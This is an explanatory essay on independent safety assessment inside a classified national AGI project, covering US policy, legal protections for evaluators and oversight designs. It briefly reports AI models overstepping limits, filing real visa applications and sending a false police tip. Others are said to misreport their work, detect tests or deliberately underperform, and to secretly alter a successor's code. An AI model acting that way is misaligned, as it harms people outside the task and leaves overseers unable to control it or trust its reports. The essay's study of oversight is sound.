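# Independent safety assessment inside a classified national AGI project

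## What a classified national AGI project is, and what exists today

In a classified national AGI project, a government owns or directs an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and keeps the models and results secret. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all intellectual work. For example, an AGI could do the jobs of a chemist, a lawyer and a programmer, and could learn another profession about as well as a capable person. The United States has not announced such a project, but the idea has had backers in Washington since 2024, and as of December 2026 some of the parts are in place.

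The safety problem in such a project is partly organisational. When an AI company misjudges its own model, journalists, competitors, courts or academic researchers may catch the mistake. In a secret state project, the same leaders would build the model, want to use it and decide whether it was safe, and very few outsiders could check their judgement. Proposed safeguards include evaluation teams with their own reporting line, teams assigned to argue the opposite case, inspectors general, outside reviewers with security clearances, recorded dissent and access for the legislature.

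### Terms

Model evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or tendencies before its developers train it further, use it or release it. For example, an evaluator might give a model a replica of a hospital's computer network and see whether it can break in unaided. The testing itself can be hazardous. In October 2026 Anthropic, a leading US AI company, disclosed that a model under test had failed to load the practice copy of a government form, found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

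Internal deployment means using a model inside the organisation that built it. For example, a laboratory that uses its newest model to write the code for the next one has deployed the newest model internally, even if no customer has used it.

Classification is the system officials use to restrict information to protect national security. The United States has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and officials choose one based on how much damage disclosure could do. Proof that a model could take over a navy's communications would probably be Top Secret. To read it, a person needs a clearance, the government's formal decision to trust that person with information up to a given level.

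A security clearance alone is often not enough to see classified information. A compartment is a subset of that information open only to people its managers have approved by name. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worked this way. Operators at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, adjusted the dials of uranium separators for months without knowing what the plant made. A special access programme is a US classified programme with tighter access limits than its classification level alone requires. The government sometimes conceals that such a programme exists. The Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft from 1981 but did not acknowledge it until 1988.

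The people who run a compartment also decide which safety assessors may look into it. An assessor with a Top Secret clearance could test a model's hacking skills thoroughly and never learn that another compartment had connected the same model to weapons planning.

### Where the proposal came from

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines how the United States might set up a national AGI project and how it could fail. It reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought it to a wide audience in June 2024. In "The Project", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI effort by 2027 or 2028. He imagined an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to a seizure of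 the companies, with the core research team moved to a secure site. He argued that companies could not keep their models from Chinese spies, and that decisions about machines far more capable than people called for an established chain of command.

Five months later, the proposal reached Congress. It was the first recommendation in the November 2024 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China. The commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. It wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their supplies under defence procurement rules. So this version would still leave much of the work to private firms, with government funding and direction.

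Matt Chessen and Craig Martell, a former Pentagon chief digital and AI officer, argued in 2025 that the Apollo moon programme is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project. The choice matters for safety assessment because NASA ran Apollo largely in public view. After a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967, the agency's review board published its findings, and senators questioned NASA managers in open hearings. An Apollo-style AGI programme could guard its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and still publish much of its safety work, while a Manhattan-style programme would hide both.

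Supporters' first argument for a state project is security. *America's Superintelligence Project*, which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and AI lab executives, reports severe vulnerabilities in how frontier AI is secured and managed. Supporters add that an elected government has a better claim than company executives to make decisions about such an important technology, and that a single project replacing several competing firms could slow down when tests went badly. Opponents answer that a state monopoly on AGI would concentrate power dangerously and push China to speed up, and that many of the best researchers would refuse to work under clearance rules. Much of the disagreement is about whether a leadership with no domestic competitor would use its lead to be cautious or would start racing a foreign competitor instead.

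### What exists in December 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Nothing in the order may be read as authorising compulsory licensing or preclearance.

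The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers may decline to take part, agencies may draw the criteria narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. The Service sees the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as keeping a model's behaviour in line with human values, towards protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks. This shift seriously limits the order's value for independent safety assessment, because a model that is poor at hacking could still deceive its operators.

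The White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, three days after the order. Its text is dated 5 June, though *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) gives 6 June. The memorandum tells agencies to adopt commercial models first, but lets them "develop AI technologies internally" where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. That clause is the closest the public directives come to permitting a state project.

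Other parts of the memorandum would also serve such a project. Officials had 90 days to plan high-security computing facilities and a test range for national security uses of AI. They had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems, at the appropriate classification, and to begin recruiting a reserve of outside AI experts. A classified annex was due by early September. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the new facilities as places to run future AI systems, which is a smaller ambition than training them. The memorandum holds commanders and agency heads accountable, and two White House officials review the testing methods. Neither the memorandum nor the executive order gives any role to an inspector general or requires a report to Congress.

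The most recent addition is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Despite its name, it is a policy task force and does not build AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) explains that Trump has been trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence". 证券时报's *白宫大动作，万亿赛道，传来重磅消息* (2026), a report in a Chinese financial daily, states that an order of 29 September makes federal agencies use the new term. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, leads the Force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

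The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day clock, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The clock runs out in mid-February 2027. The members commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that they discussed no new laws or rules, and assigned the Pentagon's Emil Michael to build a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and similar incidents. Days later, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) described the Force as concentrating on existing law to make companies behave responsibly.

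Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. The Commerce Department also has a voluntary review of new models, which has already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi (2026) in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that Commerce and the intelligence agencies were fighting over who should be in charge of such reviews. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff of the department's AI centre were reporting informally to a White House office.

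These arrangements fall far short of a national AGI project. Companies own the leading models, pay for them, train them and decide when to stop. The government examines a model if the company agrees, for a month at most under the June order, and the classified benchmarking covers only cyber abilities. But the government has more leverage than the word "voluntary" suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Klare writes that when Anthropic tried to keep its Claude model out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the defence secretary declared the company a "supply chain risk", which all but barred it from federal contracts. A government can press a company this hard without directing its research.

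It is harder to say whether any government trains frontier models itself. A state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi built the Falcon series, and Swiss federal universities released a model called Apertus in 2025, but both were well behind the best commercial models of their day. The US Department of Energy is buying the hardware. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported plans for nine new supercomputers at three national laboratories, the largest with 100,000 Nvidia processors. Large machines have many scientific uses, so buying them is not evidence of a secret training run. But the public record would look much the same if a well-kept special access programme existed, so it cannot rule one out.

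### The decisions an assessor would face

Executive Order 14409 ties the government's review to a company's plan to share a model with outside partners. A secret project might never share its model. The model could do all its work, and cause any damage, without being released, so an assessor would have to judge earlier and less visible steps.

The earliest decision is whether to start a training run. The model does not exist yet, so an assessor has to reason from tests on smaller or older models and from forecasts of what more computing power will add. The assessor also has to judge whether the site could keep the finished model secure, since a spy could copy its files. If the run is refused, the leadership will see idle machines and months of delay, but nobody can demonstrate the harm that the refusal is meant to prevent.

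Once the model exists, its builders will want to use it, most likely for their own research. This internal deployment carries risks even though no outsider uses the model, because a model that writes the training code for its successor, or the software that monitors it, can pass on its faults before anybody notices them. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to the think tank IFP, they claim that the companies are close to fully automating that research and that doing so would pose serious risks. An assessor would want to know which systems the model can change, who reads its output, and whether those people can keep up with it.

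A model's permissions tend to widen in small steps. A model that answered questions starts to run code, then gets a network connection or access to a second classified network. Each step looks minor and may never come up at a meeting. Nobody at Anthropic decided that a model should file visa applications, but testers gave it a practice task and it was able to reach the live website. Hoefer reports that another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that the company detected it only in late September. A list of what a model is allowed to do is therefore poor evidence of what it has done, and an assessor also needs the logs. NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. By that definition, the two-month delay was a failure of control, even if the tip was harmless.

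The hardest decision may be whether to resume after a pause. By then the project has lost time, the staff are waiting and the leadership has probably heard that a foreign rival is gaining. An assessor has to establish what went wrong and what has changed since. On 16 October 2026 three federal agencies, including the NSA, published voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. According to Hoefer's summary, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, keep tamper-resistant logs, look for the root cause and strengthen controls before running the system again. The agencies also want reports of near-misses. An assessor in a secret project could adopt the whole list, but a developer that only follows the list is still judging its own repairs.

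### The checks that secrecy removes

The press learns about AI companies largely from people who work there. 证券时报 recounts that David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's frontier releases, published an essay in October 2026 explaining why he had resigned and arguing that the company had fallen short of the caution required. An employee of a classified project who published its safety findings would risk prosecution, and resigning first would offer little protection. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer hand over the earnings from a book he had published without the agency's review, although the government did not contend that the book revealed classified information.

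Rival AI companies act as a check on each other because they know enough to disagree. Engineers at one company can test a competitor's released model, and a researcher whose warnings are ignored can leave for another firm. A national project that had absorbed the leading companies would have no domestic competitor with comparable knowledge. Foreign competitors would remain, but they would also work in secret, and fear of them is a standard argument for developing AGI faster.

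Courts can order the release of documents and penalize carelessness. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to an engineer. The administration's approach relies on this legal exposure. Scott Kupor, one of the Force's leaders, and other officials told Curi that outside audits and direct reports to company boards carry consequences under securities law that rival traditional government oversight. A state project has no shareholders to sue it, and the government can withhold evidence as a state secret. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), concerned the crash of an Air Force bomber that was testing secret equipment. Widows of three civilians aboard asked for the accident report, but the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it without the justices reading it. The families obtained a copy about half a century later,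 and it described poor maintenance.

When research is published, outsiders can repeat a test and may get a different result. Mowshowitz describes one such correction, in which further testing by Britain's AI Security Institute revealed a substantial gap in ability between an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and a later one. Inside a classified compartment, the first estimate might have stood. Even for companies, this check is incomplete. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the US standards agency, NIST, access to new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service observes that those agreements did not provide for publishing the results and did not include every frontier developer.

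## What makes a safety assessment independent

The argument against letting a secret project judge its own safety has four premises, each of which faces a serious objection. The premises are that the project's leaders want it to go ahead, that its assessors depend on those leaders, that secrecy stops anyone else from correcting a mistake, and that some mistakes may be impossible to undo. If all four are true, the project will eventually approve something it should have stopped, and nobody outside will know in time to help.

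### Can a secret project judge itself?

Governments appoint the leaders of an AGI project to build AGI, and those leaders' budgets, reputations and standing with the president all depend on results. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) expects organisational incentives to favour staff who make less conservative safety assessments. She also warns that when tests are inconclusive, a project may accept some risk of catastrophe because it fears that an adversary will overtake it.

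Organisations with strong reasons to proceed sometimes stop themselves. OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done. In August, OpenAI also paused some of its model work, days after its rival Anthropic insisted that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI writes that it halted some frontier training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and held back some larger runs for longer. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra also describes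 an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend and can block it before internal use.

These cases show that self-assessment can work, but they are weaker evidence about a secret project. OpenAI acted while customers, journalists and prospective shareholders were watching, and it had a commercial reason to act because a model that misreports its own work is a poor product. The September decision was also about release, and a secret project might never plan a release. A company's announced pauses don't show how often it should have paused but did not. David Robinson resigned over OpenAI's lack of caution within weeks of the September decision.

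Assessors clearly depend on leaders when both work for the same project. A director can dismiss an assessor, transfer her or cut her budget, and everyone on the staff knows it. Usually the director doesn't need to make a threat, because an assessor who wants an invitation to the next meeting may round a number down without noticing. But the people inside also know the system best. They watched the training runs, know which tests the model has probably seen before, and can tell a harmless oddity in the logs from a worrying one. An outsider with two weeks and a set of slides may miss what a junior engineer would spot in an hour.

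This objection is right that assessors need to know the system, but they can know it without depending on the director. A project can have insiders run the tests while someone other than the director controls their careers and receives their reports. The project will have trouble finding staff, since few people understand frontier models well and many of them have worked with the builders.

In a secret project, the only people who can find an error are those the project has chosen to let in. Secret organisations can still arrange competent criticism. The American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore have long reviewed each other's work, though someone had to set up that review and clear both sides to take part. Secrecy also sometimes helps people to be frank, because an engineer in a classified project has much less to fear from a plaintiff's lawyer than a company engineer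 does.

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that losing control of AI systems more powerful than people would be irreversible and probably catastrophic, so a project may be unable to learn by trial and error. A more familiar example of irreversible harm is the theft of model weights, which no one can recall. Critics can reply that staff will be able to fix most mistakes by switching a model off. They can also argue that delay can be irreversible, because the cautious side might never catch up if a hostile state reached AGI first.

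The point about delay is a good one, but it depends on a claim about the rival, and the project's leaders have an interest in that claim too. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress for their haste in building the bomb. She wants the office that tracks foreign AI to be separate from the teams building AGI, so that nobody exaggerates a rival's progress to justify going faster.

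A secret project's assessment of itself is useful evidence, and may be the best available, but a decision that is hard to reverse should not be based on it alone.

### A running case

Suppose a national AGI project has finished training a model. The director wants to deploy it internally in two weeks to write research code, because an intelligence report suggests that a foreign rival is close. The project's rules allow at most a 1% chance of a serious failure, such as the model secretly altering its successor's code. The chief evaluator has tested the model and puts the chance at 3%.

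The director may not be reckless. The 3% is a judgement based on imperfect tests, and another competent team might have said 1.5% or 6%. The director may also believe that waiting would add five percentage points to the chance of something worse happening abroad. Deployment would then look safer, even at 3%.

Independent assessment should ensure that the people who decide see the 3% figure, know that it is three times the limit, and take responsibility for any exception. It does not settle the disagreement, and an evaluator should not have to. A director who would rather avoid that accountability has several ways to do so.

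### The independence test

Six questions help to judge how well an assessor could resist such a director. Each concerns a form of leadership pressure, meaning anything those in charge do, openly or tacitly, that makes it harder or riskier to reach, record or pass on an unwelcome finding.

| Question | Form of pressure | How it might look in the running case |
|---|---|---|
| **Removal and funding:** who can remove or defund the assessor? | Dismissal, transfer or budget cuts, or fear of them | The director moves the evaluator to another post before the decision |
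| **Access:** what can the assessor see without permission? | Withholding | The evaluator gets the test scores but not the logs of what the model did overnight |
| **Scope:** who sets the assessor's question? | Narrowing | The director asks only whether the model could break out of its network |
| **Audience:** who must receive the findings unedited? | Softening or delay | An aide's summary turns "3% against a limit of 1%" into "low and falling" |
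| **Consequence:** what follows if leaders ignore the findings? | Disregard | The director files the report and deploys the model on schedule |
| **Competence:** is the assessor technically competent? | Choosing or exploiting a weak assessor | The builders announce that they have fixed the fault, and the assessor cannot check |

An assessor who may see everything "on request" has no real access if the director decides which requests to grant. Where the work is compartmented, a refusal may look like routine security.

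Narrowing an assessment's scope is harder to detect because the assessor can answer honestly and still mislead. For example, a skilled and protected team could perfectly carry out the cyber-only benchmarking under Executive Order 14409 and still clear a deceptive model.

Safety assessments can vary in consequence from a report that leaders may ignore to one that stops the project. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at US nuclear weapons plants, falls between the two. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Department of Energy must respond to the board's recommendations but need not accept them. A duty to respond at least means that a named person must give a reason for going ahead.

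Competent assessment is harder for AI than for most hazardous technologies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell when someone is testing them and may deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. So even a very good evaluator will often have to answer "we cannot tell". It then matters a great deal whether the rules treat that answer as permission to go ahead or as a reason to wait.

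The answers to these questions can't be added up into a score. An assessor whom nobody can dismiss, but who sees only what the builders choose to show her, may be worse than no assessor, because her approval would reassure people. Improving one answer can also worsen another. The people with the deepest technical knowledge tend to be those closest to the builders, and each additional person who receives an unedited report might leak it.

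### Pressure by removal: the dismissals of 2025

Removing officials is the easiest form of pressure to study because the public can usually see it. In 2025 the Trump administration removed several officials whose organisations had produced unwelcome findings.

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that he said was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, concluded in a memo of 7 April that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly disagreed, judging that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members to migrate. Emails later made public showed that the acting chief of staff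 to Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, had asked for rewriting so that opponents could not use the document against her or the president. The council kept its main conclusion.

The memo became public in early May. About a week later, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, and officials accused the two of political bias against Trump. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, responded that without evidence to justify the firings, analysts could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

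The other intelligence case began with the American strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025. Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment facilities. A preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, leaked within days, put the setback to Iran's programme at only a few months. The administration stressed that the agency had expressed low confidence in the assessment, and the CIA director said newer intelligence pointed to severe damage that would take years to repair. On 22 August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. The stated reason was "loss of confidence", with no details.

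The link between finding and dismissal is less certain for Kruse than for the council. He was dismissed two months after the finding, and at about the same time Hegseth removed two other senior officers who had nothing to do with the Iran assessment. Outside intelligence, Trump himself linked a dismissal to a finding. On 1 August he ordered Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, fired hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. He said, without evidence, that the numbers were rigged. He had dismissed a large group of inspectors general in January.

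An elected government needs some power to remove officials, because analysts can be biased or bad at their jobs, and an assessor whom nobody can remove is unaccountable. But a dismissal's effect on other assessors does not depend on its true motive. The evaluator in the running case would know that Collins's council had held to its finding under pressure and that he had lost his post five weeks later. The Venezuela finding survived, so if the dismissals changed anything, it was probably the next assessment. A finding that an analyst decides not to write down leaves no trace, so the public record shows removals far better than quieter kinds of pressure.

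### How far the law can protect an assessor

Congress has often tried to protect officials by allowing the president to remove them only "for cause", which usually means inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld such a rule for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), and dozens of agencies with multimember boards now have similar rules.

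In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Trump had removed an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, despite the statute's for-cause protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so any officer who uses that power must answer to the president and be removable at will. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing its "distinct historical tradition". A new AGI safety board could hardly claim such a tradition.

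The Court's ruling did not fully define executive power, but its examples were issuing binding regulations, deciding cases and suing in federal court. An office that only tests the government's own models and reports what it finds does none of these, so Congress might still be able to protect its head from the president. A board that could forbid the government to deploy a model would probably be in a weaker position, because it would control an executive programme. No court has decided the point, but if courts reason this way, an assessor with more power over the project will have less protection.

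The other opening concerns "inferior officers", who work under a superior and are usually appointed by a department head. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) the Court allowed Congress to protect an inferior officer with limited duties, and a chief evaluator might fit that description. *Slaughter* did not expressly address such officers, but the Congressional Research Service says the ruling raises the question of whether the president could remove them directly and may affect the job protections of ordinary civil servants.

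Staff in secret programmes have fewer job protections than most officials. Congress has let the CIA director dismiss employees when he considers it necessary or advisable in the national interest, and in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) the Supreme Court held that courts could hear constitutional claims about such a dismissal but could not otherwise review it. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not examine the merits of a decision to deny a security clearance. An evaluator who loses her clearance can no longer enter the building or read the logs, so her job may end without anyone disputing her findings.

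Congress can still make removal less useful. The Congressional Research Service lists several options, including Senate confirmation, supermajority votes and quorums, which prevent a body from acting when too few members are present. The National Transportation Safety Board already has a quorum rule. If an AGI project needed approval from a board with a quorum for internal deployment, a president who dismissed the doubters could leave the board unable to approve anything until the Senate confirmed replacements. The Service warns that such procedures can make an agency slow or unable to act. In a race, leaders would ask Congress for an exemption and might get one.

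### Two blueprints

Hastings-Woodhouse offers the more complete design for safety inside a national AGI project. She assumes that the US government has brought AGI development into one project under its direct control, takes no position on whether it should, and asks how to reduce the risks. She conducted semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance and supplemented them with precedents from government and hazardous industries. She announces four guiding priorities but sets out three: continually assessing how hard it is to make powerful AI do what people intend, keeping open the option of abandoning the race, and planning early for what happens after AGI.

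Seven "safety features" follow:

- channels for passing warnings and dissent upwards
- rules for pausing development
- a board with binding authority
- an internal audit team, possibly under a special inspector general, and a separate risk monitoring team
- an office to track adversaries and plan for crises
- a project to develop ways of verifying international agreements
- a plan for using AI to automate research

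Under this structure, technical teams would report without needing a request from the director. They would do so at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. The reports would go to the board, named officials in the executive branch, the auditors and the risk monitors. Reporting would start well below the level of danger that requires a pause, so that there is time to react.

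Any member of the technical staff could pause a training run by contacting one designated person, who would not interact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision. The president could also order a halt.

The rule for proceeding is much stricter. Technical teams would have to present a safety case before training, after the main training run, before internal deployment, and before giving the model new permissions. A supermajority of the board would then have to approve each step. In the running case, this would put the burden of proof on the director. The builders would have to persuade a supermajority of the board that the model was safe enough, so the evaluator would not have to prove that it was dangerous.

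On the independence test, the blueprint is strong on consequence and access, since board members would see as much as contractors on site, but it is weak on removal. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing the board on the model of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but she wrote nine months before *Slaughter*, and the president can probably now dismiss the members of such a commission at will.

Hastings-Woodhouse cites Toyota, where any worker on the line may pull a cord to stop production, and the airline training that encourages junior crew to speak up. These precedents are good evidence that people near the work notice problems first. But Toyota's managers wanted to find defects, so we can learn little from the cord about leaders who would prefer not to know. She also accepts that nobody may be able to write watertight safety cases for very advanced models before developers can train them,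 and that pauses are therefore likely. A government that feared a rival might respond to a pause by looking for board members with lower standards.

*America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI, is mainly about security, and much of its oversight chapter is about leaders who might misuse a system that works. Its most useful material on independent assessment is about overseers' access to researchers. It reports that some AI companies use their policy teams as a "smokescreen", giving officials selected information while researchers who want to talk to the government aren't allowed to. It recommends that overseers speak to the technical researchers "directly and constantly", with legal protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems.

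The evidence for this comes from private interviews, many of them anonymous, and the interviewees did not all agree. One former OpenAI researcher said that the company's board only pretended to oversee it, but some current employees disagreed. Still, dozens of people in both government and the laboratories complained about filtering, which makes the complaint more credible than a single grievance would be.

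The two authors also admit that oversight checks take time to build and slow the work down, and that security requires the project to share important information with very few people. They want the checks in place before anyone needs them, along with the power to halt the work if there is a serious security breach, if control looks too difficult, or if oversight itself is close to failing. They suggest using the nuclear chain of command as a model, since its designers have already had to decide who may act quickly and who must agree first.

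Their design sends researchers' unfiltered views to the project's leadership because it assumes that company executives are doing the filtering. But in the running case the director already knows about the 3%, so the unfiltered report has to reach someone above or outside the project.

### Why checks under one authority count for little

A project could adopt many of these features and still have little protection. Suppose its three checks are an evaluation team, an audit office and a safety committee, all of which answer to the director. Suppose also that there is a 0.2 probability that the director uses some form of pressure to disable all three when a decision matters. If the director does not interfere, each check still misses a dangerous model with probability 0.3, independently of the others. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

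If *d* is the probability that the director disables the checks, *f* is the probability that each check otherwise fails, and *n* is the number of checks, the chance that all of them fail is

*d* + (1 − *d*) × *f*ⁿ

For three checks this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 22%. Ignoring the director and multiplying 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 would give 2.7%. Reliability engineers call this problem common-cause failure, as when one flood stops all three backup pumps.

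| Arrangement | Chance that every check fails |
|---|---|
| Three inside checks, if the director could never interfere | 2.7% |
| Three inside checks | 22% |
| Four inside checks | 21% |
| Three inside checks and a fourth that fails only when the director disables it | 20% |
| Three inside checks, with interference half as likely | 12% |
| Three inside checks and an outside one that misses half of all dangerous models | 11% |
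| Three inside checks and an outside one as good as the others | 7% |

Adding a fourth inside check hardly helps, because the director can disable it along with the other three. Even a perfect one could not bring the figure below 20%, while an outside check that the director cannot interfere with lowers it to 7%. A mediocre outside check would still help more than a perfect inside one. Protecting the existing checks from interference also helps more than adding another inside check.

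The calculation is crude in some ways. Real pressure might silence one office but not another. An outside reviewer may also be only partly independent. If the director could also disable the reviewer in half of the cases where the inside checks were disabled, the 7% would rise to about 14%. The formula also leaves out false alarms. Each body that can stop the project will sometimes do so for no good reason, and a project with many such bodies might never make progress.

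Whether an evaluator counts as an outsider depends on who is applying the pressure. An evaluator employed by another department is outside the director's authority, provided that the director does not control her clearance. But the president has authority over both departments and their security offices, so outside checks on pressure from the president would have to come from Congress, the courts or people who do not work for the executive branch.

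## Evaluation teams with their own reporting line

An evaluation team with its own reporting line works inside government but does not answer to the people building the system. This is one way to keep evaluators from depending on the project's director. They hold the same clearances as the builders and work on the same models.

People use the word "independent" for several different arrangements. Testers on a separate team do not build the model, but they may still work for the same director as the people who do. In a separate chain of command, an official who does not need the model to succeed decides the testers' pay and postings and receives their findings. If the testers have the power to withhold approval, the project cannot take its next step until they sign.

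The power to stop work and independence from the manager do not always go together. A factory inspector may have the power to stop the production line but still work for the plant manager, who can sack him. An auditor in another department may be safe from the manager but have no power beyond writing letters.

### The risk monitoring team

In her blueprint for a national AGI project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a risk monitoring team whose only job is to estimate danger. At each major checkpoint, the team would report the approximate probability of each bad outcome if the project continued to the next checkpoint. These outcomes include losing control of the model and the model gaining abilities that would allow catastrophic misuse. The team would also estimate the total risk of catastrophe and, separately, the existential risk, and would forecast both several checkpoints ahead.

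The project's board would set the acceptable level of risk, and the board, the safety researchers and the leadership would choose what to train, deploy or abandon. The evaluation team would make neither decision. Auditors would form another separate body and check whether the project was following its own safety rules and whether those rules worked.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes the case for this division from a 1983 report on chemical hazards by the National Research Council, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. Assessing a risk means describing it as accurately as possible, while managing it involves value judgements, such as how many extra cancers a society will accept in exchange for a useful solvent. If the same officials do both, their view of what ought to happen can distort their estimate, and the public has reason to distrust it. But the council's committee did not recommend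 separate staffs, because it feared that assessors and managers would stop talking to each other.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends separate staffs. She argues that the stakes are higher for AGI and that rivalry with other countries could distort how people see the risk. She also proposes weekly meetings to keep the teams in touch.

The committee's fear is reasonable for AI. An assessor who hasn't heard that the operations staff plan to connect a model to a second network will estimate the wrong probability. But the agencies the committee studied faced lawsuits, public comment and companies with their own toxicologists, so outsiders could catch a distorted estimate. A secret project gets much less outside scrutiny, so the case for a separate staff is stronger than it was in 1983.

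The committee also pointed out that assessors have to make assumptions where data are lacking, such as how well tumours in rats predict tumours in people. AI evaluators have to do this constantly. If they choose their assumptions after seeing the results, a director can push for convenient ones, so the team would need to write down its rules beforehand.

A risk limit at each checkpoint does not by itself keep the whole project safe. Suppose the rules allow a 1% chance of a serious failure at each checkpoint, and the project passes ten checkpoints at that limit. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, even though the leadership never broke its rule. This is a good reason to have the team forecast the project's total risk as well as the risk at the next checkpoint.

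The project would also be slow to learn from experience whether the team's estimates were right. If the true risk were 3% per checkpoint, the project would have a 54% chance of passing twenty checkpoints without a failure, compared with 82% if the risk were 1%. A clean record would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure, though a director would probably cite it.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that there is no well-established method for forecasting AI catastrophes and that experts disagree enormously. She expects estimates of the next step to be better than long-range ones, and suggests the team might use the project's own models as forecasters if the board agrees. A model's own forecast would be a bad way to estimate the chance that it is deceptive.

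### Enemy strength in Vietnam, 1967

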